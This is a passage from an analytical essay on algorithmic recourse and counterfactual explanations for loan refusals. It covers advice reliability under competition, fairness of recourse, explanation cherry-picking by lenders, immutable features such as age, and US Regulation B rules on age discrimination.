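Fonseca, Bell and colleagues (2023), in *Setting the Right Expectations*, simulated this kind of competition. They started with 100 applicants. In each of 50 rounds, the ten with the highest scores succeeded and left, and between eight and twelve new applicants arrived, depending on the setting. Everyone else received advice on how to reach the latest cut-off score and could apply again. The researchers ran each setting 20 times and measured

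reliability = (people who reached the old cut-off and succeeded) ÷ (people who reached the old cut-off).

When applicants either followed the advice exactly or did nothing, reliability tended to fall over time. It fell close to zero when each rejected applicant had about a 50% chance or more of acting and at least nine newcomers arrived per round. Most of this follows from the limited number of places. The first round leaves 90 rejected applicants. If half of them follow their advice, 45 people reach the old cut-off and compete for ten places, so at most 22% can succeed, even if no newcomer beats them. Those who miss out stay in the queue, and more join them in the next round.

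The advice's reliability fluctuated more when applicants could exceed the recommended changes or fall short of them. In some of these settings, where there were fewer newcomers than places, the cut-off fell over time, so the advice was safe to follow but people worked harder than they needed to. Across all the simulations, the cut-off was rarely stable.

Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, tries to anticipate the rise in the cut-off. In this approach the decision-maker chooses which rejected people to advise and what score each should aim for, then works out where the cut-off will settle once they have all acted. The best policy minimises

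C − λV,

where C is the average effort among rejected people, V is the share of them who get in after the cut-off has moved, and λ sets how much success counts against effort. C includes the effort of people who follow the advice and fail.

In tests on four real and two artificial datasets, advice based on the expected new cut-off succeeded significantly more often than advice based on the old one. Personalised targets could achieve the highest success rates but required more effort. For low to medium success rates, one common target often gave a better balance between success and effort.

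No method can create more places. If an institution accepts 10 of every 100 applicants, at most 10 of the 90 it first rejected (11%) could get in, and only by displacing everyone it had accepted. When applicants compete, better advice mainly changes who gets the places and how much effort people waste. Jabbari's approach can reduce that waste by not advising some people to try, but those people then lose a route to acceptance that the institution offers to others.

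### What a guarantee would involve

Ceccon, Fabris and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse*, train a system by simulated trial and error to give advice that should stay valid for a chosen period, so that people can take their time and reapply with confidence. If the advice fails within that period, the applicant still bears the loss, whereas the decision-maker would bear it under a guarantee such as the time-limited promise that Wachter and colleagues suggested.

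For Ben, a guarantee would need more detail than ordinary advice. If he brings his card use below 30% and changes nothing else, he will have exactly 100 points, so he would be refused the loan if he lost points for anything else. The lender would have to tell him to pay down the card, keep his income at 25,000 or more and avoid late payments. It would also need to set a deadline he could realistically meet. A few months might be enough to pay down a card balance, but advice to get a degree would have to stay valid for years.

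The lender would then have to keep Ben's terms on file and judge him by them, even if it had since raised its pass mark to 110. It would lose money whenever the old terms made it approve someone the new model had correctly rejected. To limit these losses, it could offer shorter guarantees, or guarantee only changes that make people more likely to repay. An institution with limited places, such as a university, would also have to restrict the number of guarantees or hold places back, because it cannot promise ten places to 45 people.

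Where a guarantee would be too expensive, the next best option is to tell people how likely the advice is to work. Fonseca and colleagues suggest that decision-makers measure how reliable their advice is and tell people how uncertain it is. An applicant who knows that only one in five people succeeded after following the same advice can decide whether the effort is worthwhile.

### Who bears the cost

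A model can be equally accurate for two groups and still require much more effort from one of them. *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues, 2022) shows this with an example in which only income matters. Two groups have the same average income, but incomes in the second group are twice as spread out. A lender approves everyone above the average, which is half of each group, and in this example every decision is correct.

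Suppose incomes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10,000 a year in the first group and 20,000 in the second. The average applicant the model refuses then needs a raise of about 8,000 in the first group and 16,000 in the second to be approved. The model would still pass common tests of fairness, because they compare its decisions and not the effort needed to change them.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues define fair recourse for groups and for individuals, and both definitions account for how changing one feature may change others. Recourse is fair to groups if the easiest successful action takes refused people the same effort, on average, in each group. It is fair to an individual if the easiest successful action would have taken them the same effort had they belonged to another group and their other features had differed as a result. The group test can miss unfairness to individuals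 because advantages for some members can cancel out disadvantages for others.

One way to guarantee the individual version is to use only features that the protected characteristic does not influence, provided that people in different groups can take the same actions with the same effort. Excluding the other features can greatly reduce accuracy, since sex, age and nationality affect so many of them. In the researchers' simulations, accuracy fell from 86–91% to 58–67%. They recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy by also using the part of each excluded feature that the characteristic does not explain. They knew that part exactly because they had generated the data, but a lender would have to estimate it.

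They also examined a model trained on the Adult census records without sex, age or nationality. For people the model refused, they used a causal model to estimate how their other features would have differed if they had been of a different sex, age group or nationality. The largest gap in the effort required was for a married woman aged 38 or over, not from the United States, who worked 25 hours a week without pay. The easiest change recommended to her was to work 92 hours a week. Her estimated counterpart, an American man in the same age group, was advised to get a professional degree and work in the private sector. The researchers scored the effort at 67.0 for her and 5.5 for him.

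Those two numbers are a poor measure of the difference in effort. The 67 is the number of extra hours, while years of professional training add only a few units. Barocas and colleagues describe this problem of comparing unlike features. The case is better evidence that people who differ in sex and nationality can receive entirely different advice from a model that uses neither.

In the income example, the lender could make recourse perfectly equal only by approving everyone or no one. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest subsidies as an alternative to changing the model. Suppose everyone in the second group who is more than 15,000 below the pass mark receives 15,000. This lifts nobody to the pass mark, so the lender's decisions stay the same, but the average raise that refused people in that group still need falls from about 16,000 to 9,200. The gap between the groups shrinks from 8,000 to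 about 1,200, and the public pays instead of the lender.

Averages can also leave out people who have no usable advice. When Budde and colleagues cut the number of features each person could change from four to one, the average cost of successful advice rose by only about a third, from 0.057 to 0.077 on their scale. That average excluded everyone for whom the solver no longer found recourse, so it could stay low even when most people had lost recourse.

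Limits on what each person could change also widened a gap between men and women in these simulations. Getting a better decision was already harder for women than for men when everyone could change all four features. The gap grew when each person could change only two, even though the researchers assigned those limits at random. It grew further when the limits depended on income. When they depended largely on race, non-white women fared worst.

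Venkatasubramanian and Alfano, quoted by Budde and colleagues, raise a related worry that the people who most often need recourse are probably disadvantaged, and so have the least time, energy, money and social connections to pursue it. One applicant can pay 2,000 off a credit card by moving money from savings. Ben, who earns 30,000 and has rent to pay, might have to go without for a year to do the same. If the lender has changed its model by then, Ben will have made that sacrifice for nothing, while the first applicant will have lost little.

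### Do people understand the advice and act on it?

Research on how people respond to such advice has mostly collected their opinions. *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications* (2021) compared telling applicants what state they need to reach with telling them how to get there. In fifteen credit scenarios, participants played loan officers and ranked three explanations by how likely they were to use each one with a customer. This design can show which wording people would choose to give, but the participants had not been refused a loan and had nothing to act on.

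*An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (2024) reports a study that asked participants which of two explanations was "more actionable", without defining the term. The study measured only perceived actionability. It did not measure what the paper calls actual actionability, meaning which explanations people use to change an outcome in realistic situations.

People can rate advice as useful even when it doesn't help them choose the right action. *ACTER* (2024) describes an experiment in which people tried to diagnose and correct the failures of an AI agent. One group saw counterfactual explanations of what the agent could have done differently, and the other saw explanations that suggested no action. The first group rated its explanations as significantly more useful, detailed and actionable, but picked the correct action in 42.59% of cases, compared with 42.22% in the other group,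 which was not a significant difference. This result shows why high user ratings are weak evidence that advice works. It doesn't show that credit advice fails, because fixing a computer agent is a different task from improving one's own finances.

A field experiment on credit scores provides better evidence on behaviour. Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman (2021), in *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?*, studied more than 400,000 student-loan borrowers in the United States. Some received messages telling them that they could view their FICO score, a widely used credit score. These borrowers later made fewer late payments and had higher scores than the comparison group. In a survey, they were also less likely to overestimate their score, which suggests that some people had been neglecting their credit because they thought it was better than it was.

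This is encouraging because a simple message changed what people did, not just what they said. But the borrowers were not people who had just been refused credit, and the messages did not tell them how to satisfy a particular lender's model. People who have been refused may respond differently. De Toni and colleagues mention "scarred borrowers", who stop applying because they expect another refusal, and even excellent advice cannot help them unless they apply again.

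A lender could test recourse advice by randomly assigning refused applicants to receive either its usual reasons or a specific set of changes to make, and promising some of the second group approval if they make the changes. It would then need to measure how many people in each group reapplied, were approved and repaid, out of everyone assigned to that group, including those who gave up.

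## Should an explanation mention what the person cannot change?

A short explanation of a loan refusal that helps one applicant will often fail another. An applicant who wants to get the loan next year needs to know what they can change, while one who thinks the refusal was unfair may need to know whether age, race or sex played a part. Recourse methods leave these characteristics out because nobody can act on them.

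Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, give the example of a 65-year-old whose bank refuses a loan. The bank's model would have approved the applicant if they had been five to ten years younger, or if they had owed $50,000 less and earned $20,000 a year more. Age counted for more than any other factor. An explanation that mentioned only debt and income would be true and would give the applicant something to work on, but it would leave out the main reason for the refusal.

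### Different features for different purposes

Huang and Grote observed that the features relevant to contesting a decision tend not to be the ones relevant to recourse. Someone alleging discrimination has to show what would have happened if a feature the decision-maker should not use had been different.

Two of Huang and Grote's own examples are exceptions. In one, a bank rejects Aisha's mortgage application because her debt is too high relative to her income. If the bank tells her what ratio she would have needed, and she calculates that hers is already lower, she learns that the bank has made an error. In the other, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan, and vegan diets often contain little iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood condition that tends to cause too much iron. He could change his diet, but the counterfactual about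 diet also gives him evidence that the model's pattern does not fit him. The conflict is therefore strongest when the complaint is about discrimination.

Barocas and colleagues trace the conflict to two ideas of how to respect a person's autonomy. The first is that people need to know how their choices affect results so that they can plan. The second is that people deserve to know what counted against them, whether or not they can do anything about it. Under the second idea, a lender may have to mention features the person cannot change.

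Leaving such features out can also hide a pattern from everyone. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien cite work on a simplified model built from the data behind COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Race was often among the features whose change would have reversed a person's risk category. Someone who read only the model's recourse advice, even for thousands of defendants, would see no sign that race mattered.

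### Whether only the smallest change counts

Explanation methods usually report the smallest change that would reverse the decision. Huang and Grote imagine a company that rejected a job applicant, Kenji, but would have hired him if he had one more year of experience, or if he were white. By the company's measure the extra year is the smaller change, so it might argue that race is not the proper explanation of the rejection.

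Huang and Grote reply that Kenji should be able to rely on either counterfactual. They argue that similarity depends on context, and that there may be no sensible way to say whether another year of work is a smaller change than a different race. They would let him contest the decision with any counterfactual that varies an inadmissible feature, if the result is robust enough to justify a review, but they don't say how robust it has to be. Their reply is convincing because measures of distance aren't designed to show which features a company may use.

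If Kenji can rely on any such counterfactual, someone has to look for them all, which means checking combinations of features as well as single ones. A model might reject a woman who is not white, and still reject her if she were a white woman or a man who is not white, but accept her if she were a white man. With k inadmissible features that each have two possible values, there are 2ᵏ − 1 combinations to check, which is 3 for two features, 31 for five and 1,023 for ten. Huang and Grote conclude that the work of providing all the relevant counterfactuals rises steeply.

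Much of the extra work would fall to the applicant reading the results, since a computer can run 1,023 extra predictions quickly. The lender could report only the predictions that reverse the decision, but the applicant would then have to trust the lender's list.

Even a complete list of this kind would miss Ana's problem. If she were 25 and nothing else changed, she would have 70 points, and the lender would still refuse her, as it refuses Ben. But Ben can qualify by lowering his card use below 30% of the limit, and Ana can't because of her age. With her card use below 30%, she would have 80 points at 23 and 100 at 25. Discovering this requires changing an inadmissible feature (age) and an actionable one (card use) together.

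### Choosing the explanation that suits the lender

A complex model may have thousands of true counterfactuals for a single decision. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call it explanation hacking when someone searches through them for one that serves their own purposes. They compare it to p-hacking, in which researchers keep adjusting an analysis until it produces a publishable result.

Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) give a fictional example in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*. Bob, a lender, tells Alice that his model would have accepted her if she had earned 10,000 more and worked for two more years. She gets a raise, applies again two years later and receives the loan. But Bob knew that the model would also have accepted her if she had been a man. He had said that he preferred explanations with the fewest changes, so by his own rule he should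 have told her about gender, which would have given her grounds to complain.

They call an explanation cherry-picked if another one ranks higher under the provider's rule for choosing among the explanations its methods produce. A provider can get around this by choosing the rule afterwards. In another of their examples, a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job earns €25,000. The model would approve her if she earned €28,000 and were a man, or if she earned €26,000, had a permanent job and were 31. The first option changes two features and the second changes three, so a rule that favours fewer changes selects the first. Another common rule puts the features on a shared scale and measures the straight-line distance:

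- higher income and male: √(0.3² + 1²) = 1.044
- slightly higher income, permanent job and one year older: √(0.1² + 1² + 0.2²) = 1.025

This rule narrowly favors the second option, and the explanation no longer mentions gender. Both rules are reasonable, so an auditor who sees only the chosen rule has no reason to suspect anything.

Hinns and colleagues used census data to test how easily an auditor could catch a provider that claimed to minimise the number of changes in its explanations but secretly avoided mentioning sex, relationship or marital status. An auditor who checked the first ten people found nothing wrong, but the explanations for eight of the first 100 people exposed the provider. Auditors also cannot rely on poor quality as a warning sign, because in 25 of 100 paired comparisons, the explanations that avoided sensitive features changed fewer features on average than the unrestricted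 ones. Even with all the provider's code, an auditor can confirm only that an explanation fits the stated procedure, not that the provider never tried others.

Changing the method gives the provider still more choice. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) compares explanations from ten counterfactual algorithms for one applicant in an Australian credit dataset, and concludes that switching algorithms can bring any feature into the explanation. Wachter and colleagues recommended giving people several different counterfactuals, but that doesn't solve the problem if the lender still chooses which ones. These studies show that a lender could select explanations with little risk of detection, but not how often lenders do so.

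Advice can also mislead about who is at fault, even if the lender does not intend to deceive. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh imagine a fire that spreads quickly through a block of flats because the developer ignored safety regulations. It may be true that the fire would not have spread if the tenants had lined their walls with fountains instead of furniture and books, but a landlord who offered only this explanation would be blaming the tenants. Similarly, a bank that tells the 65-year-old only about debt suggests that the applicant was responsible for the refusal.

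The comparison works because the developer broke the rules. When a lender refuses Ben because his credit card balance is close to the limit, telling him to pay some of it off does not obviously shift blame. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh accept that the applicant is sometimes responsible. Their objection is strongest when the model may be unfair and the applicant receives only advice.

### Putting the main reasons first

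Sullivan and Kasirzadeh propose that lenders should always explain the main reasons for a decision, including any that the person cannot change. Lenders could still give advice, but should call it a recommendation instead of an explanation. To limit explanation hacking, whoever designs the explanation method would "pre-register" it, recording its assumptions in advance and keeping to the method even when the results are unwelcome. The 65-year-old would learn that age was the main reason for the refusal, and could also learn that less debt and a higher income would have led to approval.

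They do not offer a method for identifying the main reasons, and they admit that some explanation hacking would remain possible. To limit it further, Hinns and colleagues want whole sectors such as banking to agree on methods, ranking rules and reporting procedures, which would leave individual lenders with fewer choices.

Huang and Grote object that someone who wants to contest a decision needs more than the main reason for it. If a company rejected someone but would have accepted them if they had been of another race, that should be enough to start a challenge, even if race was not the main reason.

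Ana's case supports the objection. Compared with the maximum for each feature, she lost 30 points for card use, 20 for age and 15 for income. A notice that gave only the main reason would list her card use. That would be accurate, but if she paid the card down, the lender would refuse her again, with 80 points. Giving all three reasons would solve the problem on a four-line scorecard. But in a model with hundreds of features, an inadmissible feature could rank twentieth and still decide whether an applicant is approved.

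### Letting people ask their own questions

Huang and Grote would instead let people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals. Kyle Behm, the job applicant with bipolar disorder, could have asked whether the employer's software would have passed him with a better personality test result, and then whether it would have done so if he were of a different race. He would not have had to settle for a true but irrelevant answer, such as that a PhD would have got him the job. Applicants also know things about themselves that the decision-maker does not. Behm had reports from earlier jobs showing that his illness had not affected his work, but another applicant with the same test result might have had no such evidence.

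Applicants can ask only a limited number of questions, because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people. They therefore have to choose which questions to ask. Huang and Grote suggest starting with the most plausible suspicions, or spreading the questions across different kinds of feature. They would also provide a summary of the features that usually matter most, and case workers who know the model, the law and previous complaints. Case workers would make the system more expensive, and Huang and Grote leave open how much expense is acceptable.

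Freiesleben and colleagues also propose limited "what-if" questions, mainly so people can find out whether correcting a wrong entry would change the result. They want the decision-maker to show people the data it used about them and to accept further evidence. Huang and Grote likewise think checking the record directly is a better way to find errors than relying on a counterfactual to reveal them.

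Sullivan and Kasirzadeh oppose real-time exploration of a model to explain decisions, because users, companies and developers can all search until they find the answer they want. They would allow it for finding advice. They compare such searching to p-hacking, but the comparison is weaker here. Repeated testing in research produces false results that look real, while a true statement about how a model would treat Kenji stays true however many questions he asked first. His search may give a one-sided picture of the model, but a reviewer can correct that by hearing the company's side. Kenji has no such protection when a company does the searching and shows him only the result.

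Suppose Ana's lender lets her ask three questions. She asks whether she would be approved if she were 25, and the answer is no. She asks whether she would be approved if she reduced her card use to below 30%, and the answer is again no. She will learn that her age is blocking her only if she thinks to ask about both changes together. A case worker who had seen other young applicants would probably suggest that question straight away.

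Questions are less useful when the model relies on a proxy. If the lender replaced age with length of credit history, changing Ana's age would not change her score. She would have to ask about credit history and then argue that it disadvantages young people. A list of the main reasons would have the same weakness, because it would name credit history but not age.

### The case for leaving fixed features out

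The three main arguments for leaving out what people cannot change are that the information is useless to them, that it may discourage them, and that it takes up space in an explanation that has to be short.

Cheon and colleagues argue that explanations offering "reasons without recourse", which name features that would not help if changed, are not useful to the person. In one of their examples, SHAP explained a fixed prediction by naming the average age of the person's accounts and the share of revolving credit in use, which might lead the person to think that changing them would help. They suggest alerting developers or regulators to fixed predictions, and say lenders could withhold the explanation from the person.

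This is a good argument against naming changeable features that will not help, but a weaker one against mentioning age, since nobody will try to change their age. In an invented example from the same paper, the most accurate model approves people under 60 with savings of at least 60,000 and refuses everyone aged 60 or over. An older applicant with that much in savings is refused only because of age. If the lender tells only a regulator, future applicants may benefit, but this one will not have the information they would need to complain.

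Discouragement is a risk when the person has recourse. The 65-year-old might give up after hearing about age, without learning that the bank would approve someone of the same age with less debt. The bank can reduce this risk by giving recourse advice as well. When there is no recourse, discouragement may be helpful, because it could save Ana from working extra hours for a loan she still would not get. How people would react is uncertain. Cheon and colleagues measured which features the explanations named, not what people did after reading them. A randomised trial like the one suggested for recourse advice could test this by mentioning age to some applicants and omitting it for others.

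The limit on length is the most practical of the three concerns. Barocas and colleagues note that models can use so many features that listing them all would overwhelm people. In the United States, credit notices usually give no more than four reasons. If reasons and advice have to share those four places, one can crowd out the other. Cheon and colleagues describe a person whose SHAP explanation named four features, all either immutable or unhelpful. It omitted the two that would have helped, monthly income and having several credit lines. Leaving out age would make room for advice, but so would listing the advice separately.

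### What Ana would read

The wording below is invented, and assumes that the lender has checked every combination of changes Ana could make.

| Design | What Ana would read |
|---|---|
| Reasons only | "We refused your application because of your card use, your age and your income." |
| Advice only | "We have no recommendations for you." |
| Reasons and advice, kept apart | "Why we refused: your card use, your age and your income. What you could do: we have no recommendations." |
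| Plain statement | "Nothing you can do today would lead us to approve this loan, because applicants under 25 can score at most 95 points and the pass mark is 100. From your 25th birthday, we would approve you if you used less than 30% of your card limit and your income and payment record stayed the same. We may change our rules before then." |

If the lender gives Ana only its reasons, she can question its use of age. But she may also pay down her card in the hope of approval, because she hasn't been told that this will fail. Giving her only advice saves her that wasted effort but gives her no grounds for a complaint. If the lender had not checked the combinations, it might have told her to reduce her card use and earn more, and she would still have been five points short after doing both.

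Separating reasons from recommendations gives Ana the reasons without implying that she can act on them. But "no recommendations" could mean either that no change would work or that the software failed to find one. The plain statement is the best of the four for Ana because it removes that doubt, shows exactly how her age affects the result, and lets her plan.

Ben would not need the plain statement, because he has recourse. A list of reasons and a separate list of changes he could make would serve him better. A sensible general design would therefore keep reasons and advice apart, and use the plain statement when there is no advice to give. Cleo's statement would include the date when her late payment stops counting. A 72-year-old who loses points for age would have to be told that waiting will not help.

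The lender can make such a statement only about the changes it has considered, and should give a date only if it expects to keep its rules until then. It may also be reluctant to put the statement in writing. "Your age" in a list of three reasons attracts little attention, but a sentence saying that nobody under 25 can get the loan is likely to make the applicant ask whether the lender should be using age at all.

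## May a decision depend on age or another characteristic nobody can change?

Some decisions may properly depend on characteristics that nobody can change. Airlines may require their pilots to have good eyesight, and few people object to laws that keep young children out of paid work. Ana cannot make herself 25, but to show that her lender is wrong to count her age, she also needs a reason why age should not count in this decision.

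The law on this differs between countries and between characteristics. In the United States, a credit scorecard may take points off a 23-year-old because of their age, but not off a 72-year-old. In Finland, a tribunal ordered a lender to stop scoring applicants by age, sex, language and place of residence.

### Luck and responsibility

A familiar argument against counting such characteristics is that people should carry burdens because of what they have done. Nobody is responsible for an accident of birth, so nobody should be worse off because of one. *Against Immutability* (Clarke, 2015) traces this reasoning in decisions of the United States Supreme Court. In 1972, the Court struck down a rule that denied a dead worker's benefits to his children because they were born outside marriage. A year later, it struck down rules that gave the wives of servicemen more benefits than the husbands of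 servicewomen, and four of the justices wrote that legal burdens should bear "some relationship to individual responsibility".

A more general version of this idea is luck egalitarianism, the theory in political philosophy that bad luck should not leave anyone worse off than others, though their own choices may. By this standard, Ana has a better complaint than Ben, because she did not choose to be 23, while his card balance is at least partly the result of his own decisions.

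Critics reply that unequal treatment can be wrong even when people can change the characteristic, and acceptable even when they cannot. People can change their religion, but a lender that required applicants to convert would wrong them. Clarke points out that employers may select for intelligence, which some people consider innate. *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (Wachter, 2022) cites similar examples from the legal scholar Patrick Shin, including singing ability and mathematical skill. In 1976, the Supreme Court upheld a law that made police officers retire at 50, without demanding the strong justification it requires for racial distinctions.

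The argument also assumes that people did not choose the characteristics they cannot change. Clarke notes that a criminal record can be impossible to change even though it results from the person's own choices. Cleo likewise cannot undo her late payment, but she may well have been responsible for it. The argument therefore gives her little help, even though she has no recourse for 18 months. Conversely, someone born into poverty did not choose a low income but may be able to raise it, and so may have recourse without being responsible for the low income.

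Luck and choice are hard to separate. Cleo may have paid late because she was ill, or because she forgot. Clarke argues that talent, and even the motivation to work hard, may be as much a matter of luck as race or sex. Clarke also cites research suggesting that once people judge someone blameworthy, they overestimate how much control that person had. A lender that tried to count only genuine choices would have to ask intrusive questions and pass moral judgement on the answers.

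Many courts now use a revised test, which protects characteristics that people cannot change or should not have to change. The test covers religion and sexual orientation, but Clarke objects that it requires judges to decide which characteristics are central to a person's identity. Many people who face discrimination because of their weight, for example, would gladly change it and do not regard it as part of who they are. The revised test also fits age poorly, because being 23 is not a commitment that Ana should be free to keep, and she will soon turn 24 whatever she does.

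Clarke would rather examine the institution's reasons, asking whether a practice is necessary and whether biases add up to a systematic disadvantage. In Ana's case, this means asking what the lender learns from her age that it cannot learn from her finances, and whether landlords, insurers and other lenders also count her youth against her. These questions are better because the answers could show whether the lender needs the age points and how much harm they do. Control still matters to the harm, since someone who cannot change a characteristic cannot escape a bad rule about it.

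### Features that people cannot act on in practice

Wachter argues that automated decisions can leave people as powerless as Ana even when the decisions depend on things people could in theory change. For example, a lender can assess creditworthiness by how fast an applicant scrolls through a website, or whether they use capital letters in a form. An auditor listing the changes an applicant could make would count typing capital letters as easy. But an applicant who doesn't know that capitals matter has no reason to type them, so the feature is effectively fixed. Wachter calls this artificial immutability and traces it to five sources.

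| Source | Why people cannot act |
|---|---|
| Opacity | They do not know which features the model uses. |
| Vagueness | They know that their online behaviour counts, but not what good behaviour would be. |
| Instability | The model changes before they can meet its criteria. |
| Involuntary or invisible data | Software measures something they barely control, such as eye movements in a job interview. |
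| No social concept | The model groups people by patterns of clicks or pixels that mean nothing to a human. |

A lender could remove some of these obstacles by publishing its rules. Applicants would then type capital letters, although capital letters would soon stop predicting anything if every applicant used them. Publishing the rules would be less help to a job candidate whose heartbeat counted against them.

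Wachter proposes that criteria for important decisions be stable, transparent, ethically acceptable, and connected to the decision by evidence or at least intuition. She would also base these decisions only on characteristics people can control, with exceptions such as genuine job requirements.

These standards are clearer about scrolling speed than about age. Even if Ana's lender published its scorecard, left it unchanged for ten years and showed that young borrowers default more often, it would still have to show that age deserves an exception. The standards do not specify whether a higher default rate is enough to justify one.

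### Why age is a special case

An age rule can treat people equally over their whole lives even though it treats them unequally at any given time, because everyone who lives long enough passes through every age. If a lender always withholds 20 points from applicants under 25, every adult is at a disadvantage from 18 to 25. A rule against women would disadvantage the same people all their lives.

This defence works only if the rule lasts. If the lender introduced the age points five years ago, Ben was already 35 and was never disadvantaged by them. If it drops them just after Ana turns 25, the next group of young people won't be disadvantaged either, and only people of about her age will have been.

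Even a permanent age rule would not burden everyone equally. A 23-year-old whose parents can lend her the money loses little by waiting. But if Ana needs the loan for a car, and the car would let her take a job that pays 5,000 a year more, a two-year delay costs her 10,000 in earnings, and the lost experience may also lower her later pay. Equal treatment over a lifetime is a reason to judge age rules less harshly than rules about sex or race, but easier credit at 40 will not give Ana back the money she lost.

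Penalties for old age are harder to defend in this way. A 72-year-old may have enjoyed easier credit when younger, but cannot wait for the penalty to end. Some people die before the rule could affect them. These are reasons for stricter limits on penalties for old age.

### Accuracy and gaming

The main reason to use a fixed characteristic is that it may improve predictions. Suppose a lender earns 300 on each loan that a customer repays and loses 3,000 on each default. It breaks even if about 91% of borrowers repay. Suppose also that, among applicants with the same finances, 94% of those aged 25 or over would repay, compared with 90% of those under 25. Lending to 100 older applicants would earn 10,200, while lending to 100 younger ones would lose 3,000. If the lender ignored age, it would have to absorb that loss or recover it from other customers. Borrowers who defaulted could also be left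 with fees and a damaged credit record.

Knowing someone's age can also help the lender treat them fairly. Two years in the same job may be most of a 23-year-old's working life, but for a 45-year-old it could be the latest of many short jobs. A model that used length of employment without age would count those two years equally for both.

But 90 of the 100 young applicants in the example would have repaid, and the lender refuses them because of the other 10. Wachter discusses the philosopher Benjamin Eidelson's argument that relying too heavily on statistics can fail to treat people as individuals, at least when a decision-maker could reasonably get better evidence about them. Ana's lender already has some, including her record of paying on time. Age may also stand in for unstable income, missed rent payments or other things the lender could measure directly. Measuring them might cost more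 and intrude on her privacy, but it would let her benefit from a steady job and a record of paying her rent.

A characteristic's predictive power is not enough to justify using it, because that standard would permit discrimination. Wachter notes that an employer might have a rational business reason to reject women who may become pregnant, or to avoid hiring people whom its customers dislike because of their race. Both practices are still discriminatory. Software that searches for correlations makes the problem worse, because it can find that almost anything is relevant. The argument from accuracy is stronger for a pilot's eyesight than for Ana's age, because a pilot needs to see to fly safely, but Ana does not need to be 25 to repay a loan.

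Fixed characteristics are also hard to game. A lender can check a date of birth against an official document, whereas applicants in the earlier programming example could easily fake GitHub activity.

This advantage has a serious drawback, because people can't change a fixed feature through honest effort either. Lenders can often avoid the trade-off. A bank's record of two years of on-time payments is difficult to fake, but anyone with a debt and enough money can build one. The risk of gaming is therefore a reason to use features that the lender can verify. It supports using fixed features only where nothing verifiable and changeable would predict nearly as well.

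### Age in United States credit law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, with detailed rules in Regulation B, prohibits discrimination in lending based on race, colour, national origin, sex or age. It also protects characteristics that can change, including religion, marital status and income from public assistance.

It did not ban every use of age either. Under *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, part of the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Regulation B, a creditor generally may not consider an applicant's age if the applicant is old enough to make a binding contract. The main exception is for credit scoring systems that are "demonstrably and statistically sound", which may use age to predict repayment as long as they treat applicants aged 62 or over at least as well as younger ones.

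If a scorecard gives points for age, people aged 62 or over must receive at least as many as the most favoured younger group. Ana's scorecard meets this rule because everyone aged 25 or over gets 20 points. If the lender can show that the scorecard is statistically sound, it may withhold those points from her, but it must disclose her age if that was one of the main reasons for its decision. A scorecard that gave 30 points to people aged 40 to 61 and 20 to those aged 62 or over would break the rule, even though the 20 points would help the older applicants. Deducting points from a 72-year-old for being over 70 would also break it. Creditors may favour applicants aged 62 or over as much as they like.

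Some lenders use age-split scorecards, a different one for each age group. One card might cover people in their twenties or younger and use the features that best predict repayment at that age, while another covers everyone else. The CFPB does not treat this as scoring age, because the second card covers a wide age range that includes older people. If the lender put people aged 62 or over on a card with a narrower age range, it would be scoring age and would have to make sure their age did not count against them.

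A separate card could help Ana by giving less weight to a long credit history, which few people in their twenties have, and more to recent payments. It could also be harsher than the card for everyone else, because the special protection doesn't begin until 62.

The rules are stricter when a person decides without a scoring system. A loan officer may not refuse credit because of age, or because of information that relates only to age. The officer may use age only to interpret something else about the applicant's creditworthiness, and must do so case by case. For example, the officer may consider whether someone close to retirement will have enough income to repay. An older applicant might not qualify for a 30-year mortgage with a 5% deposit, but might qualify with a larger deposit or a shorter loan. The officer may also consider that a young applicant has had little time to build a long employment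 record.

| How the creditor decides | Can youth count against an applicant? | Can being 62 or over count against an applicant? |
|---|---|---|
| Statistically sound scoring system | Yes | No |
| Human judgement | Only as evidence about something else, such as future income | Only as evidence about something else, such as future income |

Some lenders combine a score with human judgement, in which case each part has to follow its own rules.

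It is strange that a loan officer may not refuse Ana for being 23, but a creditor may use a scorecard that deducts enough points for her age to rule her out. One defence is that the creditor needs statistical evidence for a scorecard, whereas a loan officer might act on a stereotype. But the officer has to consider what Ana's age means in her circumstances, while the scorecard deducts the same points from everyone under 25.

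Regulation B does not make this allowance for race, colour, religion, national origin or sex, which a creditor may not consider in deciding whom to lend to, however well they might predict repayment. A creditor also may not use statistics about which groups are likely to have children, and it must assess income from part-time work or retirement benefits individually. After approving a credit card, it may not close the account or change its terms because the customer reaches a certain age, unless it has evidence that the customer cannot or will not repay, according to the FDIC's *Consumer Compliance Examination Manual* (2024), a guide for bank examiners.

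### Neutral features and the 2026 change

A lender can also disadvantage a group without using the protected characteristic. Suppose a scorecard gives points for living at the same address for at least five years. Older people who have just retired and moved house would lose those points, even though the scorecard doesn't include age.

For nearly 50 years, Regulation B allowed challenges to such practices under the "effects test". An applicant did not have to prove that the lender meant to discriminate. A practice that disadvantaged a protected group more than others could be unlawful unless it served a legitimate business need and no less unequal practice could reasonably serve that need as well. In the address example, the lender might have had to explain why it could not use payment history instead.

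A CFPB rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 removed this test from the regulation, which now states that the Act does not provide for it. A neutral feature is still unlawful if it functions as a proxy for a protected characteristic and the lender designed or applied it "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals". Retired people could still challenge the address rule if a manager chose it to keep them out. They would no longer have a case under the regulation if the lender chose it because it predicted repayment, even if another feature would have predicted repayment just as well without disadvantaging them.

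Intention is especially hard to prove when software selects the features. A developer might give a program hundreds of possible features and keep whichever combination predicts best. The result could disadvantage older people or women without anyone intending it, and the effects test was designed for such cases.

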